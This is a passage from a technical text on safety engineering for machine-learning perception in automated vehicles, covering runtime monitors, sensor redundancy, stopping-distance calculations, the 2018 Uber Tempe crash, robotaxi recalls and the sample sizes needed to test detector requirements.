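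Mistakes in the training data can widen these ranges. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) recommends leaving out training images that the network misclassifies. In the paper's tests, a basic version of Outside-the-Box then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

The method fails if the network has never learned the signals that would reveal an unknown object. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their activations overlapped. Li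 and colleagues also found that the signals that best reveal one kind of unfamiliar image can make another kind harder to detect, so developers cannot simply select the best signals in advance.

*TRIM* (2026) analyses a lidar detector's activations over several frames to look for missed objects (lidar measures distances with a laser scanner). On nuScenes, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise identical monitor that used only one frame, and it does not require retraining the detector. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) instead trains a monitor directly on examples in which a detector missed a person. It adds information from a general-purpose vision network, because a monitor that uses only the detector's own signals may lack the information that the detector missed.

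### Plausibility of the output

Output checks use facts about the world that are true regardless of what the network has learned. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which is about aircraft landing, describes a monitor that checks for abnormal sizes and positions, labels that change between frames, and objects that disappear.

A size check estimates an object's real height from the height of its box and a distance from another source. With the focal length assumed earlier, a box 49 pixels high fits a person 1.75 metres tall at 50 metres. If the radar places the same object 100 metres away, it would be 3.5 metres tall, so either the label or one of the measurements is wrong. A life-size poster of a person would pass this check, and a minimum height set for adults would reject small children.

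Speed checks have to allow for position errors. If the component may misplace a pedestrian by 0.5 metres, a person standing still can appear to move by 1 metre between two frames. At ten frames per second, that is 10 metres per second, as fast as a sprinter. Over one second, the same error produces an apparent speed of only 1 metre per second, but the check takes ten times as long.

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) used their framework, FAME, to build a monitor for continuity. The monitor checks that any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead has a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Engineers write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measurements may change over time, and software generates the monitor from these rules. In a driving simulator, the monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processing time.

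Yang and Wang ran 100 easy scenarios and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (95% confidence interval 79% to 99%). In one run, glare made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a tracked person had disappeared. In another, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The monitor reported a failure, although a vehicle with an operating point of 0.5 would still have detected the pedestrian.

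Yang and Wang defined a failure as a violation of the rule that the monitor checks, so the detection rate mainly measures how well the monitor applies that rule. It does not establish how many dangerous errors the rule covers. In the two runs that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue, but a monitor can apply it only if another source shows which objects are real pedestrians.

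The easy runs produced no false alarms, so the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 3.6% per run. If each run lasted a minute, that limit would still allow about two false alarms an hour. Yang and Wang give no figure for the difficult runs, where false alarms are more likely.

A second sensor can reveal objects that the camera-based detector missed. If a lidar measures a person-sized object on the planned path and the detector reports nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. Lidar is useful for this check partly because changes in lighting affect it little, as *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) notes. It doesn't help when both sensors make the same mistake, for instance when dense fog hides a pedestrian from both. A map can reveal a missed stop sign but not a missed pedestrian, and it causes false alarms after workers remove a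 sign.

When two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) represent the available checks and possible faults in a diagnostic graph, which software uses to find the likely source of the error. For example, if the lidar and radar agree with each other but the camera contradicts both, the fault is probably in the camera or its software. They recreated several realistic failures in a simulator with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, where their monitors outperformed the comparison methods and needed negligible computing power.

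### What driving benchmarks measure

Most driving benchmarks for unfamiliar inputs test how well a method finds the pixels that belong to unknown objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five of them. Three focus on animals, unusual vehicles and other objects outside the training classes, and two on small obstacles such as boxes and debris. One of its measures is the false positive rate at 95% detection. Testers lower the alarm threshold until the method marks 95% of the pixels of unknown objects, then report the share of all other pixels that it also marks.

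This rate does not show how often a vehicle would receive an alarm. In an image of 2 million pixels, a rate of 1% means about 20,000 wrongly marked pixels. If they form one patch, they could look like a large obstacle, but if they are scattered along the outlines of cars, a filter could remove most of them. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* points out that methods that classify each pixel separately are often uncertain at the boundary between two objects. A monitor requirement should therefore be expressed in false obstacles per hour and specify the smallest real obstacle that the monitor must find.

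A detector can also score well on a benchmark because its training images were made in a similar way. The 2025 likelihood-ratio method trains a network on street scenes with everyday objects cut out of other photographs and pasted in at random. The network may learn to recognise the pasted edges instead of the unfamiliar objects. Fishyscapes Static, one of the five benchmarks, also inserts objects into existing street images, so a good score on it is weaker evidence than a good score on photographs of real debris.

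*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods for detecting visual anomalies on AnoVox, a large set of synthetic driving scenes, and concluded that such methods transfer well to roads. The methods mark unusual regions so that a driver can look at them. In a car without an attentive driver, software has to decide whether a marked region requires a response, and an accurate map of unusual pixels is not enough to decide this.

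### Unfamiliar inputs or actual errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by how well they detect a model's errors, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, rather than by how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs. They call this "out-of-model-scope detection". One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% after they brightened the images. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would therefore reject a correct classification about four times out of five.

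They tested their view on 54 combinations of networks and unfamiliar image sets, with new classes, changed image quality or deliberate attacks. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Even with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. Every output for an image of a new class is necessarily wrong, but the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector missed more errors when the image quality had changed. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether the researchers scored them on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting errors.

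These experiments used small images of single objects, not road scenes. But unfamiliar images are probably rarer on the road than in the test sets, which would strengthen the argument. Suppose 1% of frames are unfamiliar, and an object detector makes errors on 30% of those and 0.5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 frames, it makes 300 errors on unfamiliar images and 495 on familiar ones. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch only 38% of the errors, and 700 of its 1,000 alarms would be for correct outputs.

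Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful. A pedestrian detector may work in its first 20 frames of snow, but if nobody has tested it in snow, there is no evidence that it will find the next pedestrian. Monitors trained on past errors can also miss new kinds of error, because developers cannot collect examples of errors that nobody has seen.

Li and colleagues accept the aim of detecting unfamiliar inputs but criticise current methods, arguing that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot detect such inputs reliably. If they are right, the detector's own scores are not a reliable way to detect snow, even though there is good reason to detect it. The monitor would need other information, such as images of snow, a rain sensor or the weather report.

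Henriksson judges a monitor that uses an unfamiliarity score by the errors it lets through. He plots risk, the error rate among the outputs the monitor accepts, against coverage, the share of outputs it accepts. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors in 10,000 frames and the monitor rejects the 500 most unusual frames, which contain 60 of the errors. Coverage is 95%, and the risk falls from 1% to 40 / 9,500 = 0.42%. Rejecting 500 frames at random would have left the risk at about 1%.

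The two aims call for separate requirements. The first should limit undetected errors and false alarms within the ODD, because a correct output on an unusual image is no reason to intervene. The second should require the monitor to report when the car leaves the ODD, for example within ten seconds of snow starting to fall, even if the detector still appears to work. Testers must repeat the test for the first requirement whenever developers retrain the model, since the new model will make different errors. The test for the second remains valid as long as neither the ODD nor the monitor changes.

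## Keeping a detected or undetected error from causing harm

A vehicle can respond to a monitor's alarm in several ways, but some errors raise no alarm. The table lists the main mitigations and what each requires of the ML component.

| Mitigation | Works without an alarm? | Main weakness | What the ML component must provide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second sensor or model | Yes | Both may miss the same object | Its own output, before anything merges it with others |
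| Fusion of several sensors | Yes | One tracking error affects all sensors | Position, time and uncertainty of each detection |
| Simple checker that can veto the planner | Yes | Cannot check objects missing from its input | Position and history of every object, whatever its class |
| Cautious driving | Yes, if the car always slows in risky places | Slower journeys | The distance at which it can currently detect objects |
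| Hand-over to a person | Only if the person is watching | People react late | A warning several seconds ahead |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop | No | The stop can itself cause a crash | Enough perception to reach a safe place |

### How much time the vehicle has

Every mitigation has to take effect before the car reaches the obstacle. The distance needed to stop is

distance = speed × (detection delay + confirmation + brake build-up) + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

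Suppose the component takes 0.2 seconds to report a pedestrian who comes into view, the decision software waits for five more frames at ten frames per second (0.5 seconds), and the brakes need 0.3 seconds to build up pressure. The car then travels for one second before it starts to slow down. The table assumes hard braking at 7 m/s². The last column adds another second of waiting, for instance while the software rules out a false alarm.

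| Speed | Travelled before braking | Braking | Total | With one more second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 10 m | 7 m | 17 m | 27 m |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 20 m | 29 m | 49 m | 69 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 30 m | 64 m | 94 m | 124 m |

At 20 m/s, the component must therefore detect pedestrians at least 49 metres away, and each additional confirmation frame adds 2 metres. Waiting an extra second adds 20 metres, and braking harder, at 9 m/s², would offset only 6 of them.

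The formula also gives the highest safe speed for a known detection range. If fog reduces the range to 25 metres, the car can drive at up to 13 m/s (29 mph) and still stop in time. A planner can only set this limit if the component reports its current range, because confidence scores cover only the objects the component has already detected.

Slowing down in risky places also helps when there is nothing yet to detect. According to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026), a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). If the car braked at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it was about 5.4 metres away when the child appeared.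 Under the same assumptions, a car at 12 mph would have stopped 2 metres short of the child, and one at 25 mph would have hit the child at 21 mph.

### Two channels and the misses they share

If a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both channels, such as dense fog:

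0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is 51 in a million, or about 50 times as many. Safety engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor.

| Misses with a shared cause | Pedestrians missed by both channels, per million |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |

With a beta factor of 5%, making both channels ten times better reduces joint misses only tenfold, from 51 to 5 per million, whereas joint misses would fall a hundredfold if the channels were independent. Adding a third channel with the same weakness in fog would hardly help. Removing a shared cause often reduces joint misses more than improving either channel does.

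Some shared causes arise in development. For example, two networks may learn from images in which the labellers skipped half-hidden pedestrians. Other shared causes arise in the vehicle, where two sensors may share a power supply or sit behind the same dirty windscreen. Identical copies of a system share nearly everything. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo robotaxis drove into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

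*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) recommends using networks that differ in architecture, training data or type of sensor. It also suggests using a slow, accurate network as a reference for a faster one, but warns that limited computing power in the vehicle restricts such redundancy. Published measurements of how often different driving networks or sensors miss the same object seem to be rare. The 5% above is only an assumption, so a project has to measure the figure for its own pair of channels.

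To estimate how often both channels miss the same pedestrian, testers can collect pedestrians the camera channel missed and check how many the lidar channel also missed. If lidar found all of 60 such pedestrians, then with 95% confidence it misses fewer than 5% of those the camera misses. If the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, finding 60 misses takes about 60,000 pedestrians. The labels must come from a source independent of both channels. If annotators draw their boxes around lidar measurements, a pedestrian both channels missed gets no label and is not counted.

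The calculation also assumes that either channel alone can make the car brake, so the false alarms of both add up. If each channel causes one phantom stop per 1,000 miles, the car makes about two. If both channels have to agree, phantom stops almost disappear, but the car misses nearly 2 pedestrians in 1,000, about twice as many as with one channel. SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, requires this agreement, since its camera has to confirm what its radar reports. A compromise is to let either channel slow the car gently but require both for hard braking.

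Fusing sensor data in one network can remove the second channel. A network that receives camera and lidar data together may detect more than two separate networks would, because each sensor compensates for weaknesses of the other. But it produces only one output, so there is no second output to check it against. A project whose safety calculation relies on redundancy therefore needs at least one channel that bypasses the fused network.

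### A checker with a veto

For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on testing learned components and held workshops with Swedish automotive experts. They recommended "safety cage architectures", in which simpler software surrounds a learned function and keeps its behaviour within limits. To check a planner, this software can assume that every nearby object will keep moving in a straight line and brake if the planned route would lead to a collision.

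The checker can be conventional software developed under ISO 26262. It only has to recognise a few dangerous situations, not drive well. But if it takes its list of objects from the same ML component as the planner, neither would detect a pedestrian missing from that list. The checker should therefore receive measured positions directly from a sensor, including those of objects that no network has classified.

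Straight-line prediction also raises false alarms, because people often walk towards a kerb and then stop. The checker can avoid most of these by waiting until the last moment when firm braking would still stop the car in time. At 20 m/s, with the one-second delay above and braking at 5 m/s², that moment is 60 metres before the collision point. Anyone still on the pavement and several metres from the car's lane at that moment need not trigger an alarm.

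### The Tempe collision

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and there was no crosswalk where she was crossing. The car was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

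The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 107 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
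| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its predictions for pedestrians did not allow for crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing this way, and their training covered it.

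Her earlier positions would have been enough to predict the collision without classifying her. She was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, about 20 feet from the median judging by the lane widths, so she was walking at about 5.8 feet per second. If she continued in a straight line at that speed, she would be 42 feet from the median when the car arrived, and the car's lane extended from 33 to 47 feet. The car was 74 metres away at 3.9 seconds, so braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it before it reached her.

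The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted the operator when it began. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision completely. Hard braking would not have done so, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

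At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and its recorded speed was 43 mph. At the maximum deceleration Uber permitted, 7 m/s², it needed at least 27 metres to stop, so it could not avoid the collision within Uber's limits. Uber also limited how quickly the deceleration could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. Braking immediately within both limits, without the delay, would have lowered the impact speed to about 30 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

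Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

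The operator was the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also cited research showing that people monitor automation poorly and pay less attention the more reliably it works. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

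Each failure corresponds to a requirement that engineers could have written and tested in advance:

| Failure | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Software discarded positions when the class changed | The component shall keep an object's positions and speed when its class changes |
| Unknown object counted as stationary | The planner shall assume that an object that has moved will keep moving, whatever its class |
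| Software did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | The ODD description shall include pedestrians anywhere on the road, and path prediction shall cover them |
| One second without braking | Any check for false alarms shall fit into the time budget |
| No hard braking to reduce the impact | If a collision is unavoidable, the car shall brake as hard as it safely can |
| Volvo's braking switched off | Nobody shall disable a safeguard without replacing its full capability |
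| Distracted operator and late alert | The car shall monitor the operator's attention and give a warning early enough to act on |

Uber later made changes similar to most of these. In its own simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and started to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that false alarms would have stayed rare at 45 mph.

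### Recalls of driverless cars

In some recent cases, the car detected a hazard but responded to it wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when flood risk was high. This narrows the ODD but does not correct the response. A requirement to detect floods would not have prevented the incident, because the car did detect the water. The car also needed a requirement to stop before the water unless it could establish that the water was shallow enough to cross.

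The construction-zone recall involved both perception and planning. Waymo's cars sometimes failed to recognise a closed lane, and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The remedy for the 3,871 vehicles improves recognition and makes the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Waymo also expanded remote assistance, in which off-site staff support the car.

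Despite these measures, California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after a series of such incidents, and Waymo announced another recall over closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo was still working on the remedy.

In other cases, as in Tempe, the car lost or disregarded something it had already detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a rare situation in which a stationary Zoox robotaxi could drive off while no longer detecting a person lying beside it. Here, the component has to keep the person in memory until a sensor confirms that the space is empty. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the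 software, but most of the violations that The Straits Times reports happened after the update, and NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed.

A car's memory of a police officer's directions should also expire, because the officer may give a new signal while hidden from the car. Waymo's second recall in November followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Until a car in this situation sees the officer again, it should drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see.

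### When stopping is dangerous

NTSB quotes Arizona's definition of a minimal risk condition, a "reasonably safe state" that a driverless car reaches after a failure, for example by stopping completely. But a car that stops in a motorway lane obstructs the traffic behind it, and one that stops in floodwater or on a railway crossing puts itself in more danger. Sudden stops are also a hazard, as Uber feared. NHTSA's *PE24015 Close Resume* concerns Zoox vehicles that braked unexpectedly and were hit from behind. Zoox issued a recall, and NHTSA closed the investigation.

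The objection is a sound reason not to make an emergency stop at every alarm, but it doesn't rule out braking. A car can brake gently while it checks an alarm. From 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² for one second and then at 7 m/s² stops in 39 metres. If it doesn't brake during that first second, it needs 49 metres. If the alarm proves false, the car has slowed by 3 m/s and the driver behind has had time to react.

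For a longer failure, such as a blocked camera, the choice of stopping place matters more than the braking distance. Suppose a car on a motorway at 30 m/s needs 5 seconds to change to the hard shoulder and then brakes at 2 m/s². The manoeuvre takes 20 seconds and 375 metres, and the car has to detect lane markings and other vehicles the whole time. Stopping in its own lane at 5 m/s² takes only 6 seconds and 90 metres, so it demands less of the remaining sensors but leaves the car in traffic. A requirement can state the order of preference and the perception it depends on:

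> If the main camera fails, the vehicle shall stop on the hard shoulder or at another place outside moving traffic. It shall stop in a traffic lane only if it cannot reach such a place safely. For at least 20 seconds after the failure, the remaining sensors shall detect lane markings and vehicles well enough for this manoeuvre.

Handing control to a person instead requires the car to retain just as much perception. If a passenger needs 10 seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, a car travelling at 30 m/s has to drive itself safely for another 300 metres. It also needs a plan in case the passenger does not respond. Remote staff can help a stationary car choose a way out, but if they have to prevent a collision, they face the same delay plus that of the radio link.

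None of these manoeuvres starts if the car doesn't notice the problem. In July 2026, Zoox recalled the software of 105 robotaxis because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Software that detects smoke in camera images would address this gap. A speed limit near any emergency vehicle would also protect people when smoke detection fails or the danger is something else.

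## Testing the requirements and how much data a test needs

A detector that finds 57 of 60 stop signs has a measured recall of 95%. But a detector with a true recall of 90% would do at least as well in about one such test in seven. Testers therefore have to work out how far the true recall could be below the measured one, which determines how much data they need. For the rarest failures, no realistic amount of driving can provide enough data.

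### The test procedure

Testers can check a requirement such as "recall of at least 95%" in six steps:

1. They freeze the ML component, including its pre-processing and operating point.
2. They define what counts as one trial and what counts as a hit. For stop signs, a trial could be one frame of each physical sign, taken at a random distance between 50 and 80 metres.
3. For each partial domain, they fix the number of signs and the permitted number of misses.
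4. People outside the development team collect and label the test data.
5. The testers run the test once and calculate a confidence bound for each partial domain.
6. They accept the component only if it passes in every partial domain.

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass and fail criteria for every test case. Testers choose the cases with a suitable mix of methods from ISO 26262, such as grouping inputs that the component should handle alike, testing at the boundaries of a range, and guessing likely errors from experience.

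A vague pass criterion can turn a failure into a success. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, analyses track tests from 2020, supervised by NHTSA. Eleven cars approached a pedestrian mannequin at 40 km/h, and the testers recorded whether the collision warning came on. At night with low beam, car 11 gave a warning in 3 of 6 runs with a crossing pedestrian. The average time to collision at the warning was 0.18 seconds for pedestrians from the near side and 0.06 seconds for those from the far side, so the car was at most about 2 metres away. A criterion of "a warning at least one second before the collision" would have counted all six runs as failures. (Hsu reads longer times as slower detection, but a longer time to collision means an earlier warning.)

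The same tests show why results need to be reported separately for each partial domain. In daylight, car 5 gave a warning in all 10 runs with a crossing pedestrian, but in only 4 of 8 runs in which the pedestrian stood or walked ahead of it, facing away. This difference is not visible in the combined result of 14 warnings in 18 runs. Hsu used Fisher's exact test to calculate a 2.3% probability of a split at least this uneven if the pedestrian's direction made no difference. With so few runs, however, a high probability doesn't show that two conditions are alike. At night with low beam, car 2 gave a warning in 3 of 6 runs in one condition and 5 of 6 in the other, and the difference was not significant.

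### Sample sizes

If the true recall were exactly 95%, the probability of finding n independent signs without a miss would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.051 for 58 signs and 0.048 for 59. A detector that finds all 59 has therefore shown a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, 11 successes in 11 runs, one of the best results in Hsu's tests, support a claimed success rate of no more than 76%. Showing with the same confidence that a detector meets the rewritten stop-sign requirement, which permits one miss in 10,000 signs, takes 29,956 different signs without a miss.

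Showing 95% recall in one combination of conditions takes 59 signs, so showing it in each of Hawkins's 1,728 combinations takes 101,952. The 540 combinations that the earlier example treated as viable need 31,860 signs, and the 22 that cover all pairs need 1,298.

These tests allow no misses, which makes them hard to pass. To have an even chance of finding all 101,952 signs, a detector would need a miss rate of about 7 in a million. Testers can allow some misses if they use more signs. For k misses among n signs, they look for the miss rate p at which so few misses would have a probability of only 5%:

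Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signs from n. The resulting p is the exact binomial bound, so the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than p. The next table shows how many signs they need to keep p at or below 5%.

| Misses allowed | Signs needed | Chance of passing with a true recall of 98% | With a true recall of 99% |
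| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% | 98% |
| 10 | 336 | 92% | over 99% |

A detector that misses 8 of 200 signs has a measured recall of 96%, but it fails because its lower confidence bound is only 92.9%. The smallest test is also risky for a good supplier, because a detector with a recall of 98% fails it 70% of the time. A detector with a recall of 99% has a 98% chance of passing in all 22 partial domains if each is tested with 336 signs, or 7,392 signs in total.

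A detector that passes a test with 95% confidence can still have much more than a 5% chance of not meeting the requirement. Suppose developers submit 100 models for the 59-sign test, of which 10 have a recall of 99% and 90 have a recall just under the required 95%. On average, about 5.5 of the good models and 4.4 of the others pass, so about 44% of the models that pass do not meet the requirement. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) warns that the same is true of road tests, where the procedure limits how often a bad system passes but does not show how good a particular system is.

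They also warn against extending a test after a disappointing result. Suppose the detector misses one of the 59 signs and the testers continue to 93, where one miss is allowed. A detector with a recall of exactly 95% then has two chances to pass, which raises its total probability of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%. A second extension, to 124 signs with two misses allowed, raises it to 9.3%.

### Effective sample size

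The same dirt, angle and background recur across 59 frames of one sign. The detector described earlier, which always misses one sign in ten, has a 90% chance of detecting the sign in all 59 frames, although the test is supposed to pass such a detector less than 5% of the time.

The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would give equally precise results:

effective sample size = number of frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

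Here m is the number of frames per sign, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same sign, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 signs and 30 frames of each, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to 769 independent frames if ρ is 0.1, but only 194 if ρ is 0.5. In the second case, taking ten times as many frames of each sign would raise the equivalent number to only 199, whereas using ten times as many signs would raise it to 1,940.

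Testers can estimate the effective size without knowing ρ. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 6,019 frames from nuScenes, which come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds. The researchers draw 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, keep all the frames in each, and recalculate the result. They do this 2,000 times, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. For recall, the standard deviation of these results (the standard error) gives

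effective sample size = recall × (1 − recall) / standard error²

With a recall of 96% and a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, the effective sample size is 0.0384 / 0.000144 ≈ 267, regardless of how many frames the testers used. The method fails when the detector misses nothing, because every redrawn set then has a recall of 100% and the standard error is zero. In that case, the testers should count each scene as one observation. A perfect result in 150 scenes shows only, with 95% confidence, that the detector fails in fewer than 2% of scenes.

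Each group should contain all the data affected by the same conditions. Thirty different signs recorded on one drive still share the same low sun and lens smear, so testers who want to make a claim about weather should resample whole drives or days.

### Why driving alone cannot show 10⁻⁸ per hour

The lane-centring example allowed the vehicle 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Betschinske and colleagues explain the formula in ISO 21448 for the amount of failure-free driving that such a limit requires:

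hours required = −ln(1 − confidence) / permitted failures per hour

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, it must drive 3.0 / 10⁻⁸ hours, or about 300 million, without a failure. If all 3,871 Waymo cars in the construction-zone recall drove day and night, they would need nearly nine years. After a failure, the engineers might have to change the system and start the test again.

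Changing the statistics doesn't help much. At 67% confidence, the level Betschinske and colleagues attribute to the standard's example, the requirement is still 111 million hours. Bayesian methods start by assuming how likely each failure rate is before the test. One common assumption, Jeffreys' prior, reduces the requirement to 192 million hours without any new evidence. Betschinske and colleagues instead recommend treating all rates as equally likely. Sequential tests let engineers check the result as the data arrive. But if the risk of passing a bad system must stay at 1%, a sequential test can be shorter than the shortest ordinary test only if it rejects good systems more than 92% of the time.

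A test is more useful if it measures an event that happens more often than a crash. If one in 500 phantom stops causes a rear-end collision, as assumed earlier, a limit of 10⁻⁸ such collisions per hour corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁶ phantom stops per hour. Showing that a new car meets this limit takes 600,000 hours of driving, provided the same ratio holds for that car. Another method, extreme value analysis, extrapolates from near misses to collisions. Betschinske and colleagues find it promising because its results have agreed with traffic statistics after much less driving, but the estimates depend heavily on how the analyst measures a near miss.

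Redundancy can also reduce the testing needed if the channels fail independently. If each of two such channels fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in any hour, both fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and 30,000 hours are enough to test each one. But if 5% of failures have shared causes, as assumed earlier, the joint probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 500 times the limit. Testing each channel separately would not reveal this dependence.

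Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it.

### Weighting results by exposure

Conditions rarely occur in a test set in the same proportions as on the road. Testers can correct for this with a weighted sum like the one used earlier to find dataset gaps, weighting each partial domain's miss rate by the share of signs that the car meets there.

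Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a stop-sign recogniser that missed 3.33% of signs in ordinary images and 32.6% after they added synthetic snow. They did not weight these results by how often snow occurs. The overall miss rate would be 3.6% if 1% of signs were in snow and 6.3% if 10% were, so the same component could meet a 5% limit in one region and exceed it in a snowier one.

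Weighting can also reduce the amount of test data needed. Suppose the overall limit is one miss in 1,000 signs, and 1% of signs are in fog. A 2% miss rate in fog adds only 0.0002 to the overall miss rate, out of the permitted 0.001. Testers need 149 foggy signs to show a 2% miss rate, compared with 2,995 to show a rate of one in 1,000. The separate minimum for each partial domain still applies.

The shares need evidence too. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that automated vehicles require probabilities within the ODD, not just a list of possible scenarios. In its example, a language model scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended strongly on the assumed mix. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), also about language models, groups tasks of similar difficulty and includes the uncertainty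 about their shares in the final result. In the fog example, if weather records support any share between 0.5% and 3%, a cautious tester would use 3%. Fog then accounts for 0.0006 of the permitted 0.001, leaving 0.0004 for all other conditions.

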